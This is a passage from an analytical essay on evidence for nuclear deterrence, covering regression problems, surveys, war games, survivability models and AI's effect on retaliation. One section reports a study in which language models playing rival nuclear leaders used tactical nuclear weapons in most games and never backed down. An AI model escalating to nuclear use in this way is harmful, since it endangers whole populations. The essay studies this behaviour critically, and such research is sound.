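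One remedy is to add a penalty that keeps b finite. In the simplest case, with no other columns, the most popular penalty amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. The nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 pair-years, and the other pairs have 62.5 wars in 454,815. The added half war barely changes the rate of war for the other pairs, but it raises the rate for nuclear pairs from zero to about four and a half times that of the others. Beiser-McGrath shows that this reversal can even appear statistically significant when the dataset is large and both war and nuclear weapons are rare in it.

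Bell and Miller also used a penalised estimate, so their null result depends partly on the penalty. Rainey (2016) drew on their data in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* and found that the popular penalty often shrinks effects more than even a highly sceptical researcher would. Beiser-McGrath prefers a different penalty that never reverses the direction of the data. But when he applied it to economic sanctions and war, where the data have the same kind of gap, the result closely resembled his starting assumption.

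Other significance tests avoid the problem. The likelihood ratio test measures how much more probable the data become when the model includes an effect of nuclear weapons, and Rainey finds that it works normally under separation. On the raw counts above, it gives a p-value of about 0.64, which provides no evidence of an effect in either direction.

Raw counts treat the United States and the Soviet Union as an average pair of countries, but most pairs are far apart, weak, or both, and could hardly fight if they wanted to. If, without nuclear weapons, the nuclear pairs would have fought thirty times as often as the average pair, they should have fought about 3.3 wars, and the chance of none would have been only 4 percent. The inference therefore depends on a guess about how often these particular states would have fought without the bomb. The other variables in the data can inform that guess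 only as well as they capture what makes rivals fight. John Mueller, who thinks nuclear weapons are irrelevant to the long peace, would put the number low.

The counts also depend on how one small war is coded. Rauchhaus's table has no war between nuclear states, but the Correlates of War project counts Kargil as one. Adding it raises the war rate for nuclear pairs from zero to about nine times the average, turning an apparently vast pacifying effect into an apparent danger, so neither rate deserves much trust. "Not significantly less likely" is a fair description of such data, but it is not proof that nuclear weapons have no effect.

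### Do nuclear weapons embolden their owners?

Militarised disputes are much more common than wars, so a regression on disputes has more cases to draw on. Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less prone to these disputes than other pairs, which counts against the stability-instability paradox. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, though not more war. Bell and Miller attributed the additional conflict to ambition, since states that acquire nuclear weapons seem to take an interest in more places. They found less evidence that these states used the weapons as a shield while attacking stronger conventional armies.

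Kyungwon Suh's *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) disputed the finding that nuclear weapons embolden states, arguing that it depends on including every pair of states and pooling them in one model. Pooling assumes that pairs are alike apart from the differences the model controls for. Nuclear states differ from most others in ways the data may not record, so the effect a pooled model estimates for nuclear weapons can reflect how great powers behave regardless of their weapons. When Suh used other methods to account for these differences, the emboldening effect was no longer robust. Nuclear-armed states were, however, less likely to be the target of a dispute.

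*Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, Suh's summary for general readers, adds that this protection holds whether or not the opponent has nuclear weapons. Suh suggests that a threat to escalate is easier to believe from a state defending its own territory than from one trying to take another's, which is close to what Jervis expected. If Suh is right, Egypt in 1973 and Argentina in 1982 were exceptions to a general reluctance to challenge nuclear states. His result concerns the start of disputes, most of which involve little violence, so it is not an estimate of how well nuclear weapons prevent major war.

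### The stability-instability paradox in the data

These datasets may miss some conflict. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict, in which states hurt each other without their own forces fighting each other. Examples in *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast based on the article, include proxy wars, help for foreign armies, covert action and cyber operations. Atwell and Logan added an indicator of indirect conflict to the existing data and found that such conflict was significantly more likely when both states had nuclear weapons.

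Western help for Ukraine fits this pattern, as does much of the Cold War. But the United States and the Soviet Union had the money and the worldwide commitments to sponsor other people's wars, and they might well have done so without nuclear weapons. Showing that nuclear weapons caused this would require a comparison with two similar superpowers that lacked them, and there are none to observe.

*No Paradox Here* criticises earlier tests of the paradox for lacking relevant counterfactuals, for choosing cases where conflict had occurred, and for extrapolating from countries that have little in common with nuclear rivals. It uses synthetic control to estimate how much nuclear rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons. For a pair such as India and Pakistan, the method looks for a weighted mixture of other pairs of countries whose record of conflict before nuclearisation was similar, and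 uses the mixture's later record as the estimate. If India and Pakistan fought more than this after nuclearisation, nuclear weapons may be the reason.

The article applies this to India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States, and finds only limited support for the paradox. The comparison is fairer than one with the average pair of countries, but it can't separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of other events that happen at the same time. An insurgency broke out in Indian-administered Kashmir in 1989, around the time Pakistan became able to assemble a bomb, and no mixture of other countries reproduces that coincidence. With only three pairs, one such coincidence matters a great deal. The result is a good reason not to treat the paradox as an established law, but the paradox may still have operated in a particular crisis, as McClafferty concluded it did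 in May 2025.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, argues for the paradox using a different measure. He calls a relationship between two states stable if neither has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, whereas most of the other studies measure whether each state has them. In his model, the incentive depends on the other side's ability to retaliate and on what each side expects the other to do. Instability makes conventional war much less likely, because any fighting might set off a nuclear first strike. Trager also assembled a new dataset of stability among nuclear-armed states to examine its effect on conflict.

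In the model, secure retaliation on both sides makes conventional war more likely, whereas the theory of the nuclear revolution predicts that it calms a rivalry. This effect is hard to confirm from the historical record because only a handful of rivalries have moved from instability to stability. Any count of disputes also gives a border incident the same weight as the Cuban missile crisis, which occurred before mutual vulnerability was secure.

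### Possession and vulnerability

Trager's measure is much closer than possession to the condition that the deterrence explanation requires. A possession variable scores China in 1969, when a Soviet first strike might have destroyed its whole arsenal, the same as the Soviet Union in 1985. It also counts the decades of peace between the United States and Britain, which nobody attributes to fear of British retaliation, as peace between nuclear states. If mutual vulnerability prevents war, including pairs of states that are allied or not mutually vulnerable will make the effect harder to detect.

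Sanaei (2021) also argues that a yes-or-no measure of nuclear possession is inadequate. *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox* (Early and Asal 2018) covers only nuclear-armed pairs, from 1950 to 2001, and grades them on an index of how far each state could threaten the other's existence. But a stricter definition of mutual vulnerability leaves fewer qualifying pairs in an already small sample.

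States with dangerous enemies are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which can make the weapons look like a cause of conflict. The 805 pair-years are also not independent observations, because most of the reasons the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace in 1975 still applied in 1976.

### What eighty years without nuclear use can show

The non-use record can at least limit how high the annual risk of nuclear use has been. If the chance of use is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p) to the power n. The highest risk compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that would leave a 5 percent chance of so long a run:

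(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3 / n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For eighty years it gives 3 / 80, or 3.75 percent a year (the exact solution is 3.68). The record since 1945 does not quite rule out a risk that high, which would mean a nuclear attack every 27 years on average and about a one-in-three chance of one in any given decade.

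The 3.75 percent is an upper limit, and the true risk may have been far lower. The calculation wrongly assumes that the risk was the same every year and that each year's outcome was independent of the others. The risk was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1995. If the risk varied, the record limits roughly its average over the whole period, and a 30 percent chance of nuclear use in 1962 would be compatible with eighty years without nuclear use. The past average is also a poor guide to the risk this year. For the largest wars, the record may look more reassuring than it should, because a war that killed most people would have left few people to study the record.

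The limit is even looser for mutual vulnerability. If the superpowers became mutually vulnerable around 1964, their rivalry provides about 62 years of evidence, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of just under 5 percent a year. Adding other mutually vulnerable pairs would lower this limit only if their risks were independent of one another and of the superpowers' risk.

Suppose one theory holds that restraint is very reliable, with a 0.1 percent annual risk of nuclear use, and another holds that the world has been lucky, with a 2 percent annual risk. The chance of eighty years without nuclear use is 92 percent under the first theory and 20 percent under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the probability of the first at about 82 percent, which leaves nearly one chance in five that the annual risk has been 2 percent. Bringing the upper limit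 on the annual risk down to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without nuclear use.

Deterrence theory and the nuclear taboo both predict that nuclear use will be very rare, so the length of the record does not favour either explanation, and another eighty years without nuclear use would not change that.

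## Survey experiments and war games

Researchers can use invented crises to test whether people are restrained from using nuclear weapons by fear of retaliation, as deterrence theory holds, or by a nuclear taboo. If deterrence theory is right, people should be more willing to use the weapons when the enemy cannot strike back. If a taboo restrains them, they should refuse whether or not the enemy can retaliate, however large the military gain.

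### Targets that cannot retaliate

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans an invented news story in which al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the researchers varied how likely each was to succeed. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional missiles had only a 45 percent chance.

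Opposition to nuclear use in the study shifted too easily to fit the idea of a taboo. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), which discussed an early version of the study, noted that a belief counts as a taboo only if changing the costs and benefits does little to shift it. Respondents who opposed nuclear use mostly feared that it would set a precedent, leading other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

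Sagan and Valentino then raised the number of deaths in a 2015 survey modelled on Truman's choice in 1945, which Preble (2017) describes in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. In the scenario, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American service members, and a ground invasion would probably kill 20,000 more. Most respondents preferred an air strike on a major Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion, whether the weapons were nuclear or conventional.

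When the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians, almost half of respondents still preferred it to the invasion, and 59 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it, according to Washington Monthly. The 59 percent includes people who would not have chosen the strike themselves but would have supported a president who did. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that this approval rate, which he rounded to 60 percent, was the study's most shocking finding.

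In another version, respondents could also end the war through a deal that left Ayatollah Khamenei as a spiritual leader without political power. About 41 percent took the deal, and 40 percent still wanted the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Preble attributes this to a desire for vengeance. If he is right, this is a problem for deterrence theory as well as for the nuclear taboo, because people who want revenge may give little weight to how the enemy could retaliate.

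Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults in late 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the scenario mentioned no troop losses, about 14 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Support rose to 50 percent when continuing the ground war would kill 40,000 American soldiers. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from about 15 to 36 percent. More than a fifth of respondents would have used a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers, even when the strike would kill 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

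These respondents were still less willing to kill 2 million people than Sagan and Valentino's respondents were, even with twice as many soldiers at risk. The samples may explain the gap, since Slovic and colleagues used paid online volunteers and balanced them between the two parties. Attitudes may also have changed in nine years. In either case, the finding that support rises with the number of American lives at stake is more reliable than the exact percentages.

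Public support for nuclear use extends beyond the United States. In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use and the British the least, with the French and Americans about equal. In each country, a majority or near majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, and support fell as civilian deaths rose.

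Neither al-Qaeda nor Iran could have answered with nuclear weapons in these scenarios, so the results are evidence against a strong public taboo but do not test the deterrence explanation. They support deterrence only by elimination: if moral revulsion is weak, something else must account for most non-use. Even that inference is shaky, because about 70 percent of the preferences in the study by Slovic and colleagues were for continuing the ground war, although Iran could not retaliate in kind. Many respondents who preferred the ground war wrote that killing civilians was wrong even if sparing them meant more American soldiers died. Others expected the world to turn against the United States, or other countries to feel free to use their own nuclear weapons.

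### Reminders of law and ethics

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery suspected that the Iran survey had made Americans look more ruthless than they are. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated one of the survey's main questions with variations and found that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong. They concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life.

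According to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches, respondents were much less likely to agree to strike the city if the researchers had first asked them to think about law and ethics. This happened whether or not they knew the law or agreed with it. People familiar with the Geneva Conventions were also less likely to approve.

A question about ethics may hint at the expected answer, but the original scenario also steers respondents. It emphasises the lives of American soldiers and leaves out the lawyers, allies and dissenting officials whom a president would hear from. Reminding respondents of ethics may make the survey more like a real decision. The four scholars continued their argument about how to study such norms in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (2020).

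The rerun shows that many people have scruples that a survey can miss, but these scruples are more about killing civilians than about using nuclear weapons. They would give people little reason to oppose a nuclear strike on a remote missile base, or on any other target that a low-yield weapon could destroy with few civilian deaths.

### Varying the risk of retaliation

Testing the deterrence explanation requires varying the chance of nuclear retaliation directly, but few experiments do this. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) describes two surveys in which the enemy had nuclear weapons. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO in the Baltics. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia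 or North Korea, even after those countries had made nuclear threats.

Support for nuclear use seems lower when the enemy can retaliate, as the deterrence explanation predicts. But a war with Russia differs from a war with Iran in many other ways, and a respondent who rejects a nuclear strike on Russia may do so out of fear, moral objection or both. Schwartz therefore considers these surveys an easy test of the norm against nuclear use.

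A 2021 study by Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells comes closer to separating the two motives. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) summarises the study's two experiments, which used a representative sample of Americans in 2018. One experiment varied what respondents read about the harm that nuclear and conventional attacks do to a city, and the other varied what they read about the likelihood of nuclear retaliation. A vivid description of the harm made people less likely to support a nuclear strike, and so did an explicit risk of retaliation.

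This is good evidence that fear of retaliation restrains people, at least in hypothetical scenarios. It does not show that this fear is sufficient or necessary for restraint. The vivid descriptions also worked partly through self-interest, because they made respondents think about what such an attack would do to their own country. Moral and selfish motives are hard to separate, even in an experiment designed to do it.

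*Testing the Firebreak* reports simultaneous survey experiments in India and Pakistan about low-yield nuclear weapons in an escalating crisis. Both publics were substantially willing to answer a low-yield strike with a nuclear one, which should make the threat of retaliation more credible. But both were also substantially willing to use nuclear weapons first against a nuclear-armed neighbour. If leaders in the two countries felt the same way, mutual vulnerability would be a much weaker restraint than the theory assumes.

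### Automated threats

An experiment on British politicians tested the credibility of deterrent threats that would be suicidal to carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, reasoned that a government could make such a threat more believable by handing the launch decision to a computer, since a program will follow its instructions even when the result is ruinous. The Soviet Union partly automated this decision with Dead Hand. If the system's sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

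The researchers surveyed more than 100 members of the British parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear attack if it intervenes. Some respondents read that humans controlled the launch, while others read that an automated system would attack if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) reports that automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. The parliamentarians surveyed were nine points more likely to support backing down, but their sample was so small that this difference amounts to a handful of people.

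The parliamentarians were more willing to back down in the face of the automated threat, even though they did not, on average, find it more believable. This is puzzling because, in a simple model of deterrence, two threats with the same estimated chance of being carried out should deter equally. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. This explanation fits Schelling's view that leaders fear a process they can't control, but Schwartz and Horowitz proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

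The experiment also made automation more believable than it would be in practice, because it told respondents as fact that the system existed. A real government would have good reason to bluff about having such a system and could hardly publish the code to prove its claim. The threat in the scenario is also meant to protect an invasion. Although Britain has its own nuclear weapons, some respondents were more willing to abandon an ally when the risk of a Russian attack seemed harder to control.

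### Officials in Cold War games

Surveys of the public provide little evidence of how officials would argue through a crisis. From the late 1950s the American government ran political-military war games in which senior officials and officers played the leaders of countries in an invented crisis, then discussed why they had acted as they did. Pauly (2018) studied the declassified records of these games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*.

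Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, summarises and criticises the results. Pauly had records of 26 games from 1958 to 1972, with both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents, and looked for the reasons players gave for holding back:

| Reason | Games in which players mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| No military need for nuclear weapons | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
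| Fear of setting a precedent | 1 |

In five games, fear of retaliation was the only reason players gave for not using nuclear weapons, and in one game the only reason was lack of military need. Players always cited reputation, ethics and precedent alongside some other reason. Ludvik infers that fear of retaliation, and to a lesser degree lack of military need, could each be enough to prevent nuclear use, while the records cannot show this for the other reasons.

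This is the best controlled evidence for the deterrence explanation, because the players were the kind of people who advise presidents. At least some took the games seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by Schelling, remarked that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are".

Pauly's counts are open to question. Ludvik thinks about a quarter of the coding decisions behind them are debatable. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, players said that they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting, and that nobody would promise that a nuclear strike would not lead to escalation. Pauly counted this only as fear of retaliation, although the first remark is about military need. Some scenarios may also have given players no reason to consider nuclear weapons. One concerned Poland, and if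 it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, non-use needs little explanation.

Ludvik also takes the scarcity of ethical arguments as evidence against a taboo among policymakers. This inference is weaker, because people seldom explain why they have not done something unthinkable, and officials in a room full of officers may prefer to sound practical. The players' worry about reputation also assumes that other people would condemn a nuclear attack. But the designers of a game called DETEX had tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low in risk, and the players still objected that the weapons would not work, because they could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

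### Language models in simulated crises

A language model can play a crisis many times and write out its reasoning at every turn. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, all since replaced by newer ones, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another, choosing each turn from actions ranging from concessions to all-out nuclear war.

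AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes the best-known result as AI models resorting to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. That figure is a percentage of games rather than of individual decisions. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used at least one tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Attacks on the scale of an all-out nuclear war were rare.

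A per-game figure depends heavily on how long the games last. Payne's games averaged about sixteen turns. If the chance of nuclear use were the same every turn, a 17 percent chance would produce nuclear use in 95 percent of games. That is still an alarming rate for a decision that no government has taken since 1945, but it also means that on most turns the models did not use nuclear weapons.

Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply, and the conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. These results are nearly the opposite of what deterrence theory predicts.

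The threat of retaliation alone may be a weak restraint. The models' rivals could strike back, but the models may have lacked the revulsion that people feel at the idea of a nuclear attack. If that is why they used nuclear weapons so readily, human restraint owes more to moral feeling than deterrence theorists admit. However, the rarity of all-out attacks suggests that the threat of retaliation did restrain the models. They behaved much like the states in Powell's model of limited retaliation, which prefer small strikes. Mutual vulnerability seems to have prevented the worst outcome in most games but left room for a limited nuclear war.

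But the game itself may have produced much of this behaviour. The models suffered no real harm when their cities were destroyed, but conceding territory meant losing the game. Every game also began in a crisis, after deterrence had partly failed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and far more aggressive in games with a known end, whereas nuclear deterrence normally has no final turn after which the consequences stop.

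The lack of real consequences can't be the whole explanation, because Pauly's officials did not face any either and were much more cautious. They did, however, have careers, colleagues and memories of real wars. Their games also differed from Payne's in length, scenario and available moves, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of being human. Isolating it would require people with similar experience to play Payne's game under the same rules.

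AI Frontiers makes a different criticism, that such studies assume leaders would let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons or would follow its advice against their own judgment. It considers both politically implausible. It also points out that there are no data from real nuclear wars to train a model on. The first criticism concerns whether AI will cause a nuclear war, and would apply even if the models' play perfectly reflected how deterrence works. The second weakens any inference about leaders more, because the models had to learn about nuclear war from what people have written about it, including decades of strategy and fiction in which the weapons are used.

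Human-made scenarios have the same bias. *Politically Unthinkable*, an article on Cold War American debates about a Soviet first strike, examines why nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice. It argues that scenario designers should include the political obstacles visible in real crises. The Iran survey gave respondents two or three options, and neither they nor the language models in Payne's game had to persuade a cabinet.

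### From respondents to leaders

Public attitudes could restrain a leader who does not share them, as they seem to have restrained Dulles and Nixon. Experiments can test whether a leader today would have reason to worry about those attitudes. Schwartz ran three surveys in the United States and one in India, using scenarios based on the earlier studies, and varied which country launched the nuclear attack. Respondents were no less supportive, and no more likely to think the attack immoral, when an ally or partner launched it than when their own government did. They were less supportive when the attacker was neither, but they were also less supportive of conventional attacks by such countries.

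Schwartz reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was responsible. A president today might therefore face less outrage from allied publics than Nixon expected. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the surveys do not show how allies would react to a strike that could provoke retaliation against them. The surveys also cannot show whether Nixon was wrong about allied opinion in 1969, and his belief would have restrained him either way.

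Public surveys probably exaggerate leaders' willingness to use nuclear weapons. As Ludvik notes, the officials in Pauly's games were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. This may be because officials know more about the weapons or expect to be held responsible for the result. But these were American officials of one generation, so their caution is weak evidence about leaders in Moscow, Beijing or Islamabad today.

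Leaders may still think like the public in some ways. Slovic and colleagues later offered all their respondents a choice between the ground war, a nuclear strike killing 100,000 people and one killing 2 million. Among those who had at first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, as many who had rejected that strike accepted the smaller one. One called it "kind of like a bargain". Presidents also choose from options that others have prepared, often in a hurry. Nobody in this experiment held high office, but if officials respond in the same way, a planner who adds a smaller nuclear option could make nuclear use more likely without changing the enemy's ability to retaliate.

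## Whether retaliatory forces would survive, and what AI changes

Mutual vulnerability requires that each state could still devastate its rival with the weapons it had left after the best attack the rival could make. Nobody has ever tested this, so analysts have to estimate it by calculation. A very simple model shows what the answer depends on.

### The survival calculation

Suppose a state has N missile launchers, and each has a probability s of surviving an attack, whatever happens to the others. The chance that none survives is:

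(1 − s)ᴺ

If each of 100 launchers has a 2 percent chance of surviving, two survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 13 percent. An attacker that can destroy 98 percent of its targets would therefore still leave at least one launcher for retaliation about seven times in eight. A leader who needs a 99 percent chance of destroying all 100, as in the earlier example of a first strike, would need a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one.

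When s is small, the result depends almost entirely on N × s, the average number of surviving launchers. Doubling the number of launchers therefore protects a state's deterrent about as well as doubling each launcher's chance of survival.

The formula assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. That is doubtful if the attacker finds them all with the same satellites and software. Suppose the tracking system has a 90 percent chance of working. Each launcher has a 0.1 percent chance of surviving if the system works and a 19.1 percent chance if it fails. Two launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 13 to about 81 percent. The attack now depends on a single system, however, and if that system fails, about nineteen launchers survive on average.

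The defender may depend on a single system too. If there is a chance c that the order to retaliate never gets through, the chance of no retaliation becomes:

c + (1 − c) × (1 − s)ᴺ

With c at 50 percent, the original 13 percent rises to about 57 percent, and adding launchers cannot bring it below 50 percent. This is a good reason to spread weapons among submarines, silos, trucks and aircraft, and to have several ways of giving the order, because an attacker then needs several different methods to work at once.

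Missile defences that stop a fraction i of the surviving missiles reduce each launcher's chance of landing a warhead from s to s × (1 − i). In the original example, defences that stop half of the missiles raise the chance that nothing arrives from 13 to 37 percent. If each missile carries three warheads and the defences have to stop each one separately, the chance rises only to 17 percent. If half of the 100 launchers had survived the attack, even defences that stopped 90 percent of single-warhead missiles would let five through on average. Missile defence is therefore most valuable to a state that has already destroyed nearly all of its rival's force, so the rival may see it as part of a first strike, even if its builders sincerely describe it as protection.

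### Accuracy, sensing and the Cold War record

States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers have undermined both methods. Concrete protects a missile from a near miss, but modern warheads land much closer to their targets than older ones did. Better remote sensing makes weapons harder to hide. In the model's terms, s has fallen. A King's College London summary of the argument concludes that securing an arsenal is far harder than it used to be, and that this helps explain why nuclear rivals kept competing.

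The argument is strongest for silos, whose positions everyone knows. Even there, having many silos gives some protection. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* mentions a secret American study from 1983 that found that, on generous assumptions, a new type of missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. If each silo had a 1 percent chance of surviving, about fourteen missiles would have been left. Accuracy doesn't help against a submarine that nobody has found, so for hidden weapons the argument depends on sensing alone.

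The best evidence on sensing is historical. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Green found that US intelligence was more successful at tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War than scholars had recognised. They concluded that second-strike forces had been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed.

This success came partly because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, most famously between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. But he says it was never good enough for a completely disarming strike, which would also have had to destroy the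 silos, bombers and mobile missiles.

Both sides sometimes claim more than the record supports. Hiding nuclear forces has not always been easier than finding them, contrary to what Jervis and Glaser assumed, and a state can lose much of its advantage for a decade or two without knowing it. But finding most of one part of an arsenal falls far short of finding the whole arsenal.

### China's uncertain retaliation

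China is the best test of how survivable a nuclear force must be to deter an attack, because it relied for decades on a force with very little survivability. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a nuclear attack on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. In all three years, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu inferred that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence.

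A nuclear force can fall well short of assured retaliation and still make an attack very risky. If a state has 20 launchers and each has a 5 percent chance of surviving, one survives on average, and there is a 36 percent chance that none does. No Western planner would call that assured retaliation, but an attacker would still face a 64 percent chance of some retaliation, and by the earlier calculation a chance of about 1 percent might be enough to deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* attributes this view to optimists about deterrence, who expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly.

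China's history suggests that the threshold is higher than 1 percent. Wu calls China's approach "first strike uncertainty", meaning the other side can never be confident of a completely successful attack. He argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that the Soviet threats of 1969 showed some uncertainty was not enough. The superpowers did not begin to believe that China could retaliate until the mid-1970s, after it had deployed the DF-3, an intermediate-range missile.

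China could have made its weapons safer from attack. According to the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a notice of a talk by Wu, Chinese leaders put political control ahead of survivability and gave the nuclear taboo an important place in their thinking. If they relied partly on the taboo to restrain the United States, the decades in which China's small arsenal went unattacked are weaker evidence that uncertain retaliation deters than they seem. The United States also had little reason to attack China for much of that time.

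Missile defence particularly worried China because it had so few missiles. Wu (2015) wrote that even a small American system could neutralise China's deterrent, and that the Chinese worried as much about what the system might become as about how well it worked. Cunningham and Fravel's *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) warned that American advances might put strong pressure on China to expand its forces or adopt a riskier posture, such as launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads landed.

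### Forces and defences in 2026

China has since greatly expanded its forces. *China's Nuclear Rise* (Wieninger, 2025) describes three large fields of missile silos in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, each with room for scores of intercontinental missiles, which were revealed by satellite images published in 2021. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) put China's deliverable warheads at about 350 and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Kristensen and Korda estimated that China had roughly 620 warheads in all in January 2026. By the same estimate, the United States and Russia together have about 8,100 stockpiled warheads, of which Russia has somewhat more than half. The United States keeps 400 land-based missiles in silos and has 14 missile submarines.

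In the simple model, if each launcher has a 1 percent chance of surviving, the chance that none survives is about 61 percent with 50 launchers but only about 3 percent with 350. Wu's results for 2010 are therefore a poor guide to China's position today. But the new silos are fixed and visible, so their losses may be more correlated than those of submarines and trucks.

American missile defences remain small compared with these arsenals. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If commanders fired four at every incoming missile, they could engage eleven missiles, with about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one and about a 63 percent chance of stopping all eleven. Both estimates assume that the interceptors fail independently and that the missiles carry no decoys. A decoy that diverts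 one interceptor will probably divert the other three.

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan for a much larger system, including interceptors in space. When Trump announced its design in May 2025, he said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. It is still under development. Winter-Levy cites a cost of around $3.5 trillion over twenty years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not an arsenal the size of Russia's. With present technology, Golden Dome does not threaten Russian retaliation and would have trouble stopping China's. Its importance for mutual vulnerability depends on whether the technology becomes much better or cheaper.

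### The case that an AI lead could disarm a rival

AI could make it better and cheaper. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that the effect on nuclear deterrence is the most important thing about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, because its rivals can still destroy it, but if deterrence fails, the race gravely threatens international security whoever wins.

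*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most developed case that retaliatory forces could become vulnerable. The technologies that would threaten them, such as dense satellite surveillance, more precise weapons and large missile defences, mostly exist already but cost too much or take too long to build at the necessary scale. Pimpale expects AI to automate much of the engineering by the mid-2030s and to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by an order of magnitude. His argument does not depend on new physics or superintelligence. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford these systems, while a state with weaker AI could not build countermeasures fast enough. He estimates that this would take the leader two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt such a buildup.

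Pimpale's assumption about software is easy to accept. He notes that developers already use AI widely to write code, and that the length of the tasks it can handle has been growing exponentially. His assumption about hardware is more doubtful because, as he points out, even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to build and test things in the physical world. If each test of an interceptor takes a year, better designs shorten the programme only by reducing the number of tests.

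James Fearon, a political scientist, disagrees. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, also expect deterrence to survive, because physical limits would remain and rivals would respond. They discuss three ways of escaping retaliation: destroying all of a rival's weapons, disabling its command system, and building missile defences good enough to stop whatever it launches.

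### Submarines

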